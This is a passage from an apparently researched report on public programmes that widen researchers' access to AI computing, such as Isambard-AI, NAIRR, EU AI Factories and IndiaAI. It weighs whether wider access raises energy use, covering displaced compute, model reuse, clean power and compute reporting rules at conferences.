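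UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* sets out the rules for the Gateway route, which UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, designed for newcomers and which offers the smallest awards of computing time. Assessors consider whether the project is a novel use of AI, what it will produce, and how it supports the government's priorities. They sort applications into three tiers and allocate time to the top tier first, drawing lots where necessary and favouring people who have not used the service before. Successful applicants get access about a month after applying and have three months to use their 10,000 hours. Projects that have used over 90 per cent of their hours can ask for another 5,000. Energy use is not a factor in these decisions, and applicants do not have to estimate their electricity or carbon, although the list of suitable topics includes more efficient algorithms.

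### Programmes in the United States, Europe and India

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024 as a pilot led by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It combines time on publicly funded supercomputers with cloud credits and model access donated by companies, so it has no single chip count or power rating to compare with Isambard-AI's. In September 2026 NSF set up a permanent operations centre, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run together (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*).

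A month earlier NSF had announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs, starting with ten, intended to serve students and teachers as well as researchers (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). If ten hubs shared the money equally, each would receive $10 million, about a thirtieth of what Isambard-AI cost. That is enough to put modest machines in many places, but not to build a large one. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* finds that hardware costs and the number of researchers who depend on shared computing are both growing faster than public investment.

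The European Union's AI Factories are centres built around public supercomputers, which offer computing time, training and technical help to researchers and companies. Smaller centres called Antennas connect countries without a Factory to one elsewhere. EPCC's *UK AI Factory Antenna represented at EuroHPC User Days 2026* (2026) describes a growing network in which Edinburgh's supercomputing centre works with HammerHAI, a German Factory for manufacturing, engineering and research. The EU is also putting €20 billion into AI Gigafactories. In 2025 the European Commission planned for each to have about 100,000 advanced chips and to train very large models. Because these are partly industrial projects, their size is a poor guide to how much time academics will get.

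In 2024 India, a lower-middle-income country, began the IndiaAI Mission, through which the government rents GPUs from private companies and offers them to researchers, start-ups and students at a subsidised price. By late 2025 it had signed up about 38,000 GPUs, at roughly 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. That is about seven times as many as Isambard-AI has, but India has some 20 times Britain's population. Because they have to pay, Indian applicants have more reason than British ones to request only what they need, though a student without a grant may find even the subsidised price too high.

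The next table compares these facilities by size. The power figures, except Isambard-AI's, are estimates that assume 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the figure for an H100 with the Olmo 3 parameters. Newer chips draw more, and some of India's draw less.

| Facility or programme | Chips | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5 |
| IndiaAI Mission, late 2025 | about 38,000 | about 48 |
| One planned European Gigafactory | about 100,000 | about 125 |
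| Data centre used by Anthropic | over 220,000 | about 275 |

### Why governments and researchers want wider access

Besiroglu and colleagues are mainly concerned with independent scrutiny. If only companies can build and study the largest models, fewer people without a commercial interest will be able to check how those models behave, and companies sometimes have good business reasons not to publish. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* describes groups doing this kind of checking on Isambard-AI. One is looking for skin-tone bias in apps that detect skin cancer, and another is studying how easily AI agents can be corrupted. Besiroglu and colleagues favour expanding compute only with conditions. They want public programmes to concentrate on safety, security, understanding existing models, and other research that industry is likely to neglect.

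Besiroglu and colleagues want support for unusual ideas with a high chance of failure and for neglected work, such as research on tropical diseases that mainly affect poor countries and on languages with few written resources. Companies have little to gain from a good model of Cornish, but researchers have used Isambard-AI to train language models that cover Cornish, Welsh and Gaelic.

Programmes also train people. Few people can learn to run a large model across many chips without a large machine to practise on. This is one reason to reserve some machine time for first-time users, as the Gateway route does, even when more experienced applicants might make better use of it.

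The argument from fairness concerns who gets to shape AI. Ahmed and Wahed worried that a small group of firms and elite universities, less diverse than the general population, would decide what AI research is about and overlook biases that affect other people. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues extend the argument to poorer countries, which they say face a "double penalty" because they lack both computing power and clean electricity to run it. By their estimate, training Llama 3.1 would emit 750 tonnes of carbon dioxide in Sweden and 14,737 in India. A rule that prioritised low-carbon projects could therefore exclude the researchers whom wider access is meant to help, unless they could use machines in other countries.

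Governments also justify these programmes on economic grounds. The British guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* calls the programme crucial to AI innovation and the government's growth agenda. Salmon cites an official estimate that public spending on AI compute returns six pounds for each pound spent. This priority affects who gets compute time, because the Gateway assessors ask how a project supports industrial strategy or other policy, but not whether a company would have done the work anyway. A project that helps a profitable industry can therefore score as well as one that no company would take on.

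Different research questions need different kinds of access. Testing whether a commercial chatbot gives biased medical advice takes a hosted model and a few kilowatt-hours. Adapting a model to a neglected language may need only released weights and a few GPUs. Other questions require training a model from scratch. Pontus Stenetorp of UCL, whose BritLLM project builds language models on Isambard-AI, wants to know how far such models generalise from their training data and how far they memorise it. The cleanest test is to train a model on data whose contents are exactly controlled, then change the data and train another.

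## Does widening access make computing research less sustainable?

Giving more researchers computing time means more experiments, and every experiment uses electricity. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues divide sustainability into environmental, economic and social parts. They place fair access to computing in the social part and argue that it conflicts with the environmental part. People who call for wider access often overlook the energy it would take, and advocates of greener AI often don't consider researchers who have almost no compute.

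One paper rates approaches to AI on two scales: climate awareness, or attention to environmental impact, and resource awareness, or attention to who can afford to take part. Work on efficient models scores high on climate awareness and low on resource awareness, while work on fairness and inclusion does the reverse. The largest commercial models score low on both. The paper's main example of the conflict between the two aims is the "double penalty" on poorer countries, which are short of both compute and clean power.

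Bakhtiarifard and colleagues do not oppose wider access. They recommend affordable cloud platforms and open models for poorer countries, and want campaigners for a "right to compute" to ask for a "right to sustainable compute" instead. But they do not estimate how much harm wider access does. The claim that it makes research less sustainable on balance needs five premises:

1. A lack of compute limits what researchers do, so more compute leads to more experiments.
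2. The compute that an access programme provides is additional, meaning that nobody would have used it anywhere without the programme.
3. The energy behind each result does not fall enough to make up for the extra experiments.
4. Clean electricity does not cancel the harm.
5. The benefits of the research do not justify the harm that remains.

The first four premises, if true, establish only that wider access has an environmental cost. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues do not assert the fifth.

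### Whether compute holds researchers back

According to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*, every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Some researchers clearly cannot get the computing time they need, even allowing for the extra demand that free access attracts. In *The exclusionary costs of large-scale computing*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Liu and Sakha describe a woman in Iran who asked her sister abroad to buy her a good GPU because sanctions had made GPUs scarce and expensive at home.

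Compute is only one of the limits, though. Liu and Sakha searched more than 15,000 papers from three large AI conferences and found that the share of NeurIPS papers mentioning GPUs rose from under 5 per cent in 2011 to over 30 per cent in 2020. Counts by Bakhtiarifard and colleagues suggest that the growing need for GPUs did not drive poorer countries out. Lower-middle-income countries had about 0.5 per cent of NeurIPS papers from 2011 to 2013, when few papers needed special hardware, and about 1 per cent in 2025. The early figure represents only about five papers, so the rise means little. But these countries were almost absent before GPUs became standard, which points to older barriers that compute alone would probably not remove.

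Suppose a university laboratory with one GPU receives a server with eight. One GPU running all year uses about 11,000 kilowatt-hours under the Olmo 3 parameters, and eight would use 88,000. The laboratory would reach 88,000 only if its members could plan experiments and interpret results fast enough to keep all eight GPUs busy. If they have work for only three, and the other five idle at 175 watts each, the server uses about 49,000 kilowatt-hours, a third of it for idle GPUs.

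The extra runs may also add little. If results improve with the logarithm of the number of settings tried, trying eight times as many settings brings only three times the gain of trying twice as many. Repeating an experiment to check that a result was not luck is a better use of the same computing time. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) note in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* that good scientific practice calls for many such repeats, and that reviewers also ask for larger experiments. A laboratory with new GPUs could easily use them for either repeats or larger experiments.

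So the first premise holds for many researchers, but eight times the hardware rarely means eight times the research.

### Additional and displaced compute

A laboratory that moves its jobs to a better machine may use less energy. For example, running V100s for 10,000 hours a year in a machine room with the industry's average PUE of 1.5 would take about 7,800 kilowatt-hours, at 300 watts per chip and a server factor of 1.74. A newer A100 does the same work in 4,000 hours at 30 per cent more power. On a shared machine with a PUE of 1.2, the year's work would take about 3,300 kilowatt-hours, or 58 per cent less.

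The laboratory keeps the whole energy saving only if it does the same amount of work and switches off its old machines. It can do 2.4 times as much work before its energy use returns to the old level, so an allocation of 10,000 A100-hours would raise its energy use slightly above that level. If a new student takes over the old V100s, those machines also continue to use electricity.

The same reasoning applies to a whole programme. Let E be the energy that the new machine uses, *a* the share of its work that researchers would otherwise have done elsewhere, and *r* the energy those other machines would have needed for a job, divided by what the new machine needs. Then:

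net change in energy = E × (1 − a × r)

The table applies this to a machine that draws 5 megawatts all year, which is 44 gigawatt-hours.

| Share of work displaced from other machines | Net change if other machines use 1.2 times the energy (GWh) | Net change if they use 2.4 times the energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +44 | +44 |
| 13% | +37 | +30 |
| 42% | +22 | 0 |
| 60% | +12 | −19 |

The row for 13 per cent comes from the May 2026 survey of Isambard-AI's users, 87 per cent of whom were doing work they could not otherwise have done. The share of users is a poor proxy for the share of GPU-hours, and some users may have dropped smaller projects for new ones. But if the survey is even roughly right, most of the machine's compute is additional, and displaced work offsets between a sixth and a third of its electricity.

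Nearly all the additional energy use from widening access results from decisions to build or enlarge machines, rather than from changes in who uses them. Isambard-AI runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity, so time given to one group comes mostly from another, and the machine draws about the same power either way. Reserving a tenth of an existing machine for newcomers therefore widens access with almost no additional environmental impact.

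Some of a new machine's compute may also displace computing that companies would have done. Varoquaux and colleagues describe chip shortages in which the large cloud providers had privileged access to chips. When manufacturers can sell every chip they make, a company would probably have bought and run the chips that a government buys. The programme then mainly changes who does the computing, although manufacturers will eventually expand to meet the added demand. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the compute in public programmes adds to the world total.

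### Released models and the energy behind each result

Wider access might still lower the energy used for each result. More efficient chips lower it, but researchers often use the energy saved to run more experiments. Reusing a trained model is more promising, because one group's training run can replace many others.

Suppose a thousand research groups each need a language model. If each trained a small one with 10,000 GPU-hours, the smallest British award, they would use 10 million GPU-hours in total. If a laboratory instead released a model that took 8.3 million GPU-hours to develop, as Olmo 3 did, and each group spent 24 hours adapting it, the total would be slightly under 8.4 million. The release would save a modest amount of compute and give the groups a much better model. But most of the groups would never have trained their own model, and if fewer than about 840 would have, the release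 uses more compute than it saves.

If the developer would have trained the model anyway, the only new compute is the 24,000 GPU-hours of adaptation, and the release saves compute if at least three of the thousand groups would otherwise have trained their own. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba build models for their own products, so they would probably have trained most of them anyway. Researchers concentrate on a few such models. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 69 per cent of new fine-tuned and adapted language models by February 2026, and Meta's Llama for 11 per cent.

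Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, warn that the compute used to make derivatives adds up. A derivative is a model made from a released one, for example by fine-tuning it or by storing its parameters at lower precision so that it runs on smaller machines (quantization). Each takes little compute to make, but there are many of them, and developers rarely report how much compute they used. Raza and colleagues checked the Hugging Face pages of ten models. The pages listed training GPU-hours for four of the five original models but for none of the five derivatives. This shows a gap in reporting, though the sample is small and three of the derivatives were quantized versions that probably took little compute to make.

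Their estimate of the total is much less convincing. They take Llama 3, which needed 7.7 million GPU-hours for its two original sizes, and assume 146 derivatives at between 1 and 500 GPU-hours each. They conclude that the derivatives used between half and three times as much compute as the original training. But even at 500 GPU-hours each, 146 derivatives would use 73,000 GPU-hours, about 1 per cent of the original training. Reaching half would take 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each.

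The figure of 146 derivatives also belongs to another model, IBM's Granite 3.1. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses it as an example in tracing the relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Popular models have many more. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) counted 8,530 public adapters for seven widely used models in November 2026. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains without changing the original model.

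In a worked example, Raza and colleagues train an adapter for the smaller Llama 3 model in 4 hours on one GPU. At that rate, the 8,530 adapters would have taken about 34,000 GPU-hours. Developers also make trial runs that they never publish. Supervised fine-tuning for Olmo 3 took 14 times the compute of its final runs alone, and at the same ratio the adapters would have taken about 480,000 GPU-hours. That total covers the adapters of seven models and is only 6 per cent of what Llama 3 took.

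Many companies and researchers fine-tune models without publishing them, and this estimate leaves those models out. Nobody knows how many there are, but their total compute could be large. The estimate also leaves out derivatives that take far more than a few hours to train. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 16 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face to models made by continued pretraining, in which a developer trains a released model further on a large new dataset. Training Apertus 1.5, which started from an earlier version's parameters, took 9 million GPU-hours, more than the original training of Llama 3. A few derivatives like this could use more compute than tens of thousands of adapters.

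Together, the small derivative models on Hugging Face account for a noticeable amount of compute. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counts 2,669,509 public model repositories in February 2026. If each had taken 4 GPU-hours, they would have used a total of 10.7 million GPU-hours, about a third of the 30.8 million that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. As Raza and colleagues point out, nobody can give the true figure without better reporting. On present evidence, though, reusing released models greatly reduces the energy behind a typical result.

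A programme can also change the energy used per result by how it divides a fixed amount of compute. A million GPU-hours could support one project or a hundred projects of 10,000 hours each, and on the same machine either choice uses about the same electricity. The single project could produce a model that thousands of others reuse, since a million GPU-hours is about three-fifths of what the Allen Institute used for its first OLMo models. The hundred smaller projects would train more people and test more ideas, though some would duplicate work by running the same comparison methods.

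Diminishing returns favour the smaller awards. Varoquaux and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,527 papers estimating that reducing the error rate on ImageNet to 5 per cent would take 567 times as much compute. Later methods may have needed less than this estimate, but a large project that uses its compute to gain the last few points of accuracy achieves little for the energy it consumes. A large project is easier to justify if others will use what it produces.

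### What clean electricity leaves

The University of Bristol says that Isambard-AI uses only zero-carbon electricity. If that removed all of the machine's emissions, researchers could use it without limit and not affect the climate. Location makes a great difference to emissions. Generating the electricity to run eight GPUs all year emits about 3.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide on the French grid, the same as for one GPU on the Texas grid. The laboratory that went from one GPU to eight could have avoided any increase in electricity emissions by renting the eight in France.

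Robertsen (2024) reports that the data centre of LUMI, a European supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, ran on hydropower in 2023 and recovered 26.72 gigawatt-hours of heat for the town's district heating. By his figures, the recovered heat avoided 2,895 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It was equal to 58 per cent of the energy the data centre used, so the total was still about 46 gigawatt-hours.

LUMI's electricity comes with guarantees of origin, which certify that a power station has supplied an equal amount of renewable electricity to the grid. In *Vattenfall’s hydropower runs Finnish supercomputer*, Woellwarth describes a contract for up to 100 gigawatt-hours a year from the Swedish power company Vattenfall. Certified hydropower can come from dams that have run for decades. If LUMI had not bought electricity from such a dam, another customer would have used it, and a power station on the grid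 would have burned less fuel. In that case, the certificate changes who can claim the renewable electricity but has little effect on total emissions.

CSC, the Finnish computing centre that hosts LUMI, partly answers this objection by saying that the surrounding region produces more hydropower and wind power than it needs. If the power lines out of the region are full, a data centre there uses electricity that would otherwise go to waste. If the lines have room, the surplus would have gone to customers elsewhere, and the objection still applies.

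At roughly the Swedish average of 45 grams per kilowatt-hour, LUMI's electricity would cause about 2,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, less than its recovered heat avoided. At the world average of 481 grams, it would cause about 22,000 tonnes, and the heat would offset only an eighth of that. The true effect depends on which power stations responded to LUMI's demand, and a certificate does not identify them.

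Clean electricity also does not reduce emissions from making the hardware. For Isambard-AI running all year, these come to about 620 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year using Morrison and colleagues' value, or about 2,800 using the higher figures from Morand and colleagues. Electricity from a grid like Texas's would add 14,500 tonnes, so genuinely clean power would still remove most of the total. Raza and colleagues add that water use can do serious local harm even where its global share looks small.

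Researchers could avoid the double penalty by using a machine in another country. An Indian group with time on a Swedish machine would escape both the shortage of compute and a grid that emits about 20 times as much per kilowatt-hour as Sweden's. But Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also want countries to own and control the infrastructure they depend on, which remote access does not give them. Remote access also lasts only as long as the host country allows it. Liu and Sakha report that sanctions have cut Iranians off from global cloud services and from some features of GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The risk of losing access may be acceptable to a researcher who needs a few thousand GPU-hours for one project, but a government planning its own medical or legal models has more reason to worry.

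### The size of the harm

Judging whether the benefits justify the harm requires an estimate of the harm. *Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer comes online with new grid connection* (Jones, 2025) gives the machine's connection as 5 megawatts. That is the most it should draw, and drawing that much all year would use 44 gigawatt-hours. The 2023 figures for LUMI imply a similar average draw of 5.3 megawatts.

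The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, some 11,000 times the maximum Isambard-AI could use in a year. It puts that year's growth at 17 per cent, an increase of about 70 terawatt-hours, or roughly 1,600 times that maximum.

The table compares this with larger facilities. Except for LUMI's, the energy figures assume full power all year, so they are upper limits for the stated power.

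| Facility or programme | Power (MW) | Energy in a year (GWh) | Share of 2025 data-centre electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5 | 44 | 0.009% |
| LUMI data centre, 2023 | 5.3 | 46 | 0.009% |
| Britain's planned programme in 2030 | 19–100 | 166–876 | 0.03–0.18% |
| IndiaAI Mission, late 2025 | about 48 | about 420 | 0.09% |
| One planned European Gigafactory | about 125 | about 1,100 | 0.23% |
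| Data centre used by Anthropic | about 275 | about 2,400 | 0.5% |

A hundred machines the size of Isambard-AI would use less than 1 per cent of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. University clusters and rented cloud servers would add to this, but even if they used several times as much as the national machines, academic research would account for a small part of the total.

Scientific Computing World's *Isambard-AI marks first year with 1,000 research projects and major AI breakthroughs* reports that the machine served more than 4,000 users in its first year. At full power, it would have used at most 44,000 kilowatt-hours per project and 11,000 per user. The per-user figure is about as much electricity as one GPU uses running all year.

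Whether that much energy is justified depends on the project. Some users check medical apps for bias or build models for languages that companies neglect, and 44,000 kilowatt-hours is hard to call excessive for work that protects patients. The same amount of energy would be much harder to defend for a project that tunes a model to gain a fraction of a point on a familiar test. No programme publishes enough about its results to compare them with the energy used, so nobody knows what share of projects fall into each group. Still, at this scale a modest number of valuable projects could justify the energy used by a whole machine.

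An average of this kind doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues point out that climate change harms poorer and disadvantaged communities most, but most access programmes serve researchers in rich countries. Among the large programmes, India's is the main exception. A British machine narrows the gap between British universities and large companies, but it may widen the gap between Britain and Nigeria. The case for the benefits is therefore strongest for programmes that reach researchers in poorer countries, and fairly little public compute currently reaches them.

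Their concern is also more persuasive for the largest projects. They argue that countries' pursuit of AI sovereignty, the ability to develop and control their own systems, helps drive the competition for compute. A Gigafactory would use about 25 times as much electricity as Isambard-AI, and part of that would serve industry. If a government justifies a Gigafactory as a way to give researchers access to compute, its environmental impact should be weighed against what researchers actually get from it.

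### A small share that may grow

Raza and colleagues reject the objection that AI is too small to worry about. They accept that data centres use only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and that transport and heavy industry produce far larger shares of emissions. But they argue that any small sector could be excused on these grounds, and that the growth rate matters more than the present share. Electricity use by AI servers is growing by about 30 per cent a year, and changes are easier to make before companies have built the data centres and settled their habits.

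This argument is good for AI as a whole but weaker for research access. A public machine has a fixed capacity, which grows only when a government pays for more. Britain plans a large increase by 2030. If the new machines were no more efficient than the present ones, they would use about 0.9 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency projects that all data centres will use about 945 by then. The programme's share would be ten times Isambard-AI's share today, but still less than a thousandth. Stopping the expansion would affect the total far less than a small change in commercial growth would.

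Research may affect energy use more through its methods than through its own electricity consumption. Varoquaux and colleagues trace the preference for ever-larger models to AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Graduate students built it on a few GPUs and outperformed a system that had needed tens of thousands of ordinary processors. This gain in efficiency put strong results within reach of people with little money. Companies and researchers then scaled up the same method until the largest training runs took millions of GPU-hours.

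AlexNet shows that a small academic project can change how an industry uses energy. It is weaker evidence that giving researchers more compute would encourage waste, because AlexNet's developers had very little. Researchers also develop techniques that make training and fine-tuning more efficient, and companies adopt those too. In recent years, companies have probably influenced academics more than the reverse, since companies build most of the largest models and academics try to keep up. Varoquaux and colleagues describe how reviewers and benchmarks reward scale, which pushes university laboratories to depend on companies for compute.

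If research habits spread to industry, how researchers use their compute could matter more than how much they have. A programme that funds careful comparisons, smaller models and independent testing could improve industry's habits, while one that rewards only record scores would reinforce the competition for them. Nobody has measured this influence, so it isn't yet evidence that wider access raises or lowers industry's energy use.

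### Whether research should need less compute

Varoquaux and colleagues argue that the field should value research on smaller systems, because many useful problems do not need large ones. In one study they cite, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted the outcome of epilepsy surgery as well as deep learning did. A robot that could do household tasks such as serving food used an image model with 11 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For data in tables, the usual form in business, methods based on decision trees often beat neural networks and run much faster.

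They also show that performance levels off as models grow, on tests ranging from medical images to text. But a flat curve on an old test may mean only that the test is nearly solved, and the largest models have kept improving at harder tasks. Their examples are good evidence for a narrower claim, that researchers often choose a bigger model than the problem requires.

Liu and Sakha treat this as a question of fairness. Ahmed and Wahed had encouraged giving more computing equipment to researchers who lack it, but Liu and Sakha worry that doing so reinforces the idea that nobody can contribute without such equipment. They think democratising AI should mean letting people share in its benefits and help decide what it is for, which doesn't necessarily require giving everyone a GPU.

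Counting papers that mention GPUs does not show that research has become more wasteful, since a GPU can do the same work as many ordinary processors for less energy. But the concern about waste is sound. If reviewers expect experiments on hundreds of gigabytes of data, each new access programme helps some researchers meet the standard while the standard keeps rising. Lowering the expectation would save energy and help everyone who still has no access.

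Reducing the compute that research needs does not fully replace access to compute. Experiments on a small model cannot show how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters behaves, and outsiders who want to check a company's claims about training may have to train a sizeable model themselves. The researcher in Iran needed a GPU regardless of the field's habits. But for most researchers with little or no compute, the first useful step takes at most thousands of kilowatt-hours. Energy is a greater concern for awards of hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, where it is reasonable to ask whether a smaller experiment would answer the same question.

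## What researchers, reviewers and conferences can change

Replacing a large experiment with a smaller one reduces the energy used to produce a result. The laboratory's total energy use falls only if nobody uses the freed GPU time for other runs, and on a busy cluster somebody usually does. Most proposed changes to research habits, peer review and conference rules would reduce the energy used per result, but only a few would limit total energy use.

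### What one project could have saved

The logs that Kyutai kept while developing Moshi are the best evidence of how much compute better habits could save. The table uses the breakdown by López-Rauhut and colleagues to estimate how many of the project's 3.26 million GPU-hours would have been saved by halving three kinds of run.

| Change | Share of project's compute | Saving | GPU-hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
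| Halve failed runs | 10% | 5% | 163,000 |
| Halve debugging | 3.9% | 2% | 64,000 |
| Halve ablations and safety analyses | 11% | 5.5% | 179,000 |
| All three | 24.9% | about 12% | about 406,000 |

Twelve per cent of Moshi's electricity is about 0.6 gigawatt-hours. Kyutai could also have tested its models less often during training. Testing took 7.2 per cent of the compute, but we can't simply add half of that to the 12 per cent saving. The figure comes from a separate breakdown of what happened inside each run, which leaves out the text language model, and failed runs and ablations included some testing too. If testing took the same share of every logged run, halving it as well would bring the saving to about 15 per cent.

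Even 12 per cent is probably optimistic. Debugging prevents larger failures, so a team that halved its debugging might lose more compute than it saved. López-Rauhut and colleagues instead recommend debugging on scaled-down models and less powerful machines, which keeps the check but uses less compute. The compute used by failed runs is also hard to reduce, because Kyutai already cancelled most of them quickly, and the 1,472 failures averaged only about 220 GPU-hours each.

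The few largest runs matter more than debugging. The 19 longest averaged about 44,000 GPU-hours, so skipping three of them would have saved as much as eliminating all the debugging. A team can't know in advance which runs it will regret, but it can spend a day discussing each one before starting it.

### Cutting runs without weakening the evidence

If a team skips an ablation, other groups may copy a useless component and waste compute on it in every model they train. López-Rauhut and colleagues therefore suggest reducing the compute ablations use, through smaller models, smaller datasets or much shorter training. At Kyutai, 13 ablation runs took more than a GPU-year each, or at least 114,000 GPU-hours together. Training those 13 for a tenth as long would have saved about 3 per cent of the whole project's compute, more than half of the saving shown in the table for halving all the ablations.

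A component that helps a small model may not help a large one. This risk is greatest for new kinds of model, where nobody has yet worked out how to predict large-scale results from small experiments. A reasonable compromise is to run every ablation at small scale and repeat at full size only those that the paper's main claim depends on.

Training starts from random numbers, so the same method gets a slightly different score each time, and careful researchers average over several random starting points, called seeds. If method A is half a point better than method B on average, and each method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, then the difference between their averages over n runs each has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/n). B comes out ahead about 24 per cent of the time with one run each, 11 per cent with three and 6 per cent with five.

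Going from five seeds to one saves 80 per cent of the compute for that comparison and makes a wrong conclusion four times as likely. For a recommender system that trains on half a kilowatt-hour, the saving is too small to justify the added risk. Repeating a 44,000-hour run five times is infeasible, so researchers have to measure the variation between seeds on smaller versions.

Reviewers also influence the number of runs. López-Rauhut and colleagues ask them to consider how much compute an extra ablation would take before requesting it. There is some evidence of unnecessary requests in another field that relies on large computers. In *Community attitudes towards the environmental cost of computational fluid dynamics research*, van Heel and King (2025) report numerous anecdotes from academics about referees who pressed for more large simulations with negligible benefit. Respondents to their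 survey at the University of Manchester said that 38 per cent of their simulations went wrong and needed repeating, and only 29 per cent produced results used directly in publications. Only 24 of about 100 invited researchers replied, and fluid dynamics differs from machine learning, so these figures can't be applied directly to machine learning.

### Reporting compute and energy

NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects papers without one before review. Under its guidelines, authors should state the processor type, memory and running time for their experiments, and estimate the total compute. They should also disclose whether the whole project, including preliminary and failed runs, took more compute than the experiments in the paper. Authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why. ACL and its sister conferences ask authors, including those who only ran existing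 models, whether they reported the number of parameters, the total compute in GPU-hours and the hardware.

Compliance is partial. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, used a language model to search all 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. About 40 per cent reported in some form how much computation their methods required, and about 1 per cent mentioned environmental impact. The 40 per cent figure somewhat understates compliance, since some NeurIPS papers are purely theoretical and have no compute to report.

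Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, used software to search for the number of GPUs in papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The software found the number in only 16.5 per cent of the papers from 2022 to 2024. But in a sample of 312 papers, it found the number in 116, while human readers found it in 172. If it missed the same proportion everywhere, about a quarter of the papers gave the number. Conferences that enforced reporting rules tended to have higher reporting rates.

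Hao and colleagues also asked first authors how many GPUs they had used, and could compare the answers with the text of 140 papers. In 46 per cent of these, the authors had used more GPUs than they reported, and in 15 per cent they had used fewer. Some of the extra GPUs had run experiments that the authors left out. Others were in clusters that went unreported, because authors often described only the cluster that had run most of their experiments.

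CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, made a compute form mandatory for all submissions in 2026. Only the hardware section is compulsory, and it takes about five minutes to fill in. Authors can also choose to report the compute needed to reproduce the main result and the total for the whole project, including failed attempts. Reviewers never see the form, but authors who complete the optional parts can win awards for efficiency or for sharing their logs.

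Hiding the form from reviewers protects authors from prejudice against very large or very small budgets, and probably makes them more honest. But it also prevents reviewers from using the form to penalise wasteful projects. The compulsory answers give little information about energy use because they leave out running time.

McGinness and colleagues want every paper to report its total carbon emissions. They expect this to change behaviour, just as writing down meals can improve a person's diet, but they don't test the idea. Papers at leading language conferences reported their GPUs far more often in 2025 than in 2020, yet their median hardware capacity rose almost 14-fold. Reporting did not stop this growth, though it may have slowed it.

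Reporting may have more effect when researchers don't know how much compute they use. In the Manchester survey, 35 per cent of respondents could not estimate their monthly computing time. Respondents also rated carbon footprint the least important factor in choosing a method, at 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.85 for accuracy. Knowing their compute use would help only if they also began to care about it. Reporting is useful mainly because the other changes depend on it. Nobody can reward efficiency or enforce a limit without knowing how much compute a project used.

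### Judging efficiency as well as accuracy

Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from ACL, NeurIPS and CVPR in 2019 and noted each one's main claimed contribution. Between 75 and 90 per cent, depending on the conference, claimed better accuracy. Only 10 per cent at ACL and 20 per cent at CVPR claimed an efficiency gain. The researchers proposed that reviewers give efficiency more weight and that authors plot accuracy against the computation used, so that readers can see how much computation each extra point of accuracy requires.

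"Green AI" recommended measuring computational work in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a program performs. The count is the same on any machine, whereas carbon depends on the local grid, and electricity and running time depend on the hardware. The measure ignores memory use, and two programs that implement the same model can need very different numbers of operations. Chips also rarely run near their peak speed, so operations don't convert reliably into kilowatt-hours.

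NeurIPS now tells reviewers that a paper showing improved efficiency can be as valuable as one with a new method. McGinness and colleagues go further and propose a rule for choosing among models, which they call the Smallest Model that Achieves the Job. Each candidate has an accuracy A and an uncertainty Δ. A model is acceptable if

A(best) − A(model) ≤ √(Δ(best)² + Δ(model)²)

and the researcher picks the acceptable model that uses the least compute. Suppose the best model scores 91.0 with an uncertainty of 0.8, and a smaller one scores 90.2 with an uncertainty of 0.6. The gap is 0.8 and the limit is 1.0, so the researcher uses the smaller model. McGinness and colleagues applied the idea to their own study. They compared eight language models on 200 papers, found that the five strongest agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time, and used the smallest of the five for the rest.

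Under this rule, testing on fewer examples makes a poor model easier to accept, because the uncertainties are larger. Authors would need to set the size of the test before seeing the scores.

McGinness and colleagues also propose a measure of training efficiency, called *k*. They fit each model's accuracy during training to the curve

A = A(max) × (1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t is the compute, energy or carbon used so far, A(max) is the accuracy that training approaches, and t₀ shifts the start of the curve. A larger *k* means that the model approaches its limit with less compute. Each further amount of ln 2 ÷ *k* halves the remaining gap. In small tests on images, text and tables, the models with higher *k* took less carbon to train. But a model can reach a poor limit quickly, so *k* is meaningless without A(max). It also depends on the local grid if t is in grams of carbon, and it covers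 one training run and leaves out the trials before it.

### Counting the trials

To include those trials, authors can report performance as a function of the tuning budget, as López-Rauhut and colleagues recommend. They cite a 2019 paper by Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, who showed how to do this without any extra runs. A researcher tries n randomly chosen settings and sorts the scores from lowest (v₁) to highest (vₙ). The best score to expect from k trials (here k is just a count) is then

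expected best = Σ vᵢ × [(i/n)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/n)ᵏ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that vᵢ is the highest of k scores drawn at random from the n. The table applies the formula to two invented methods, each with four trials.

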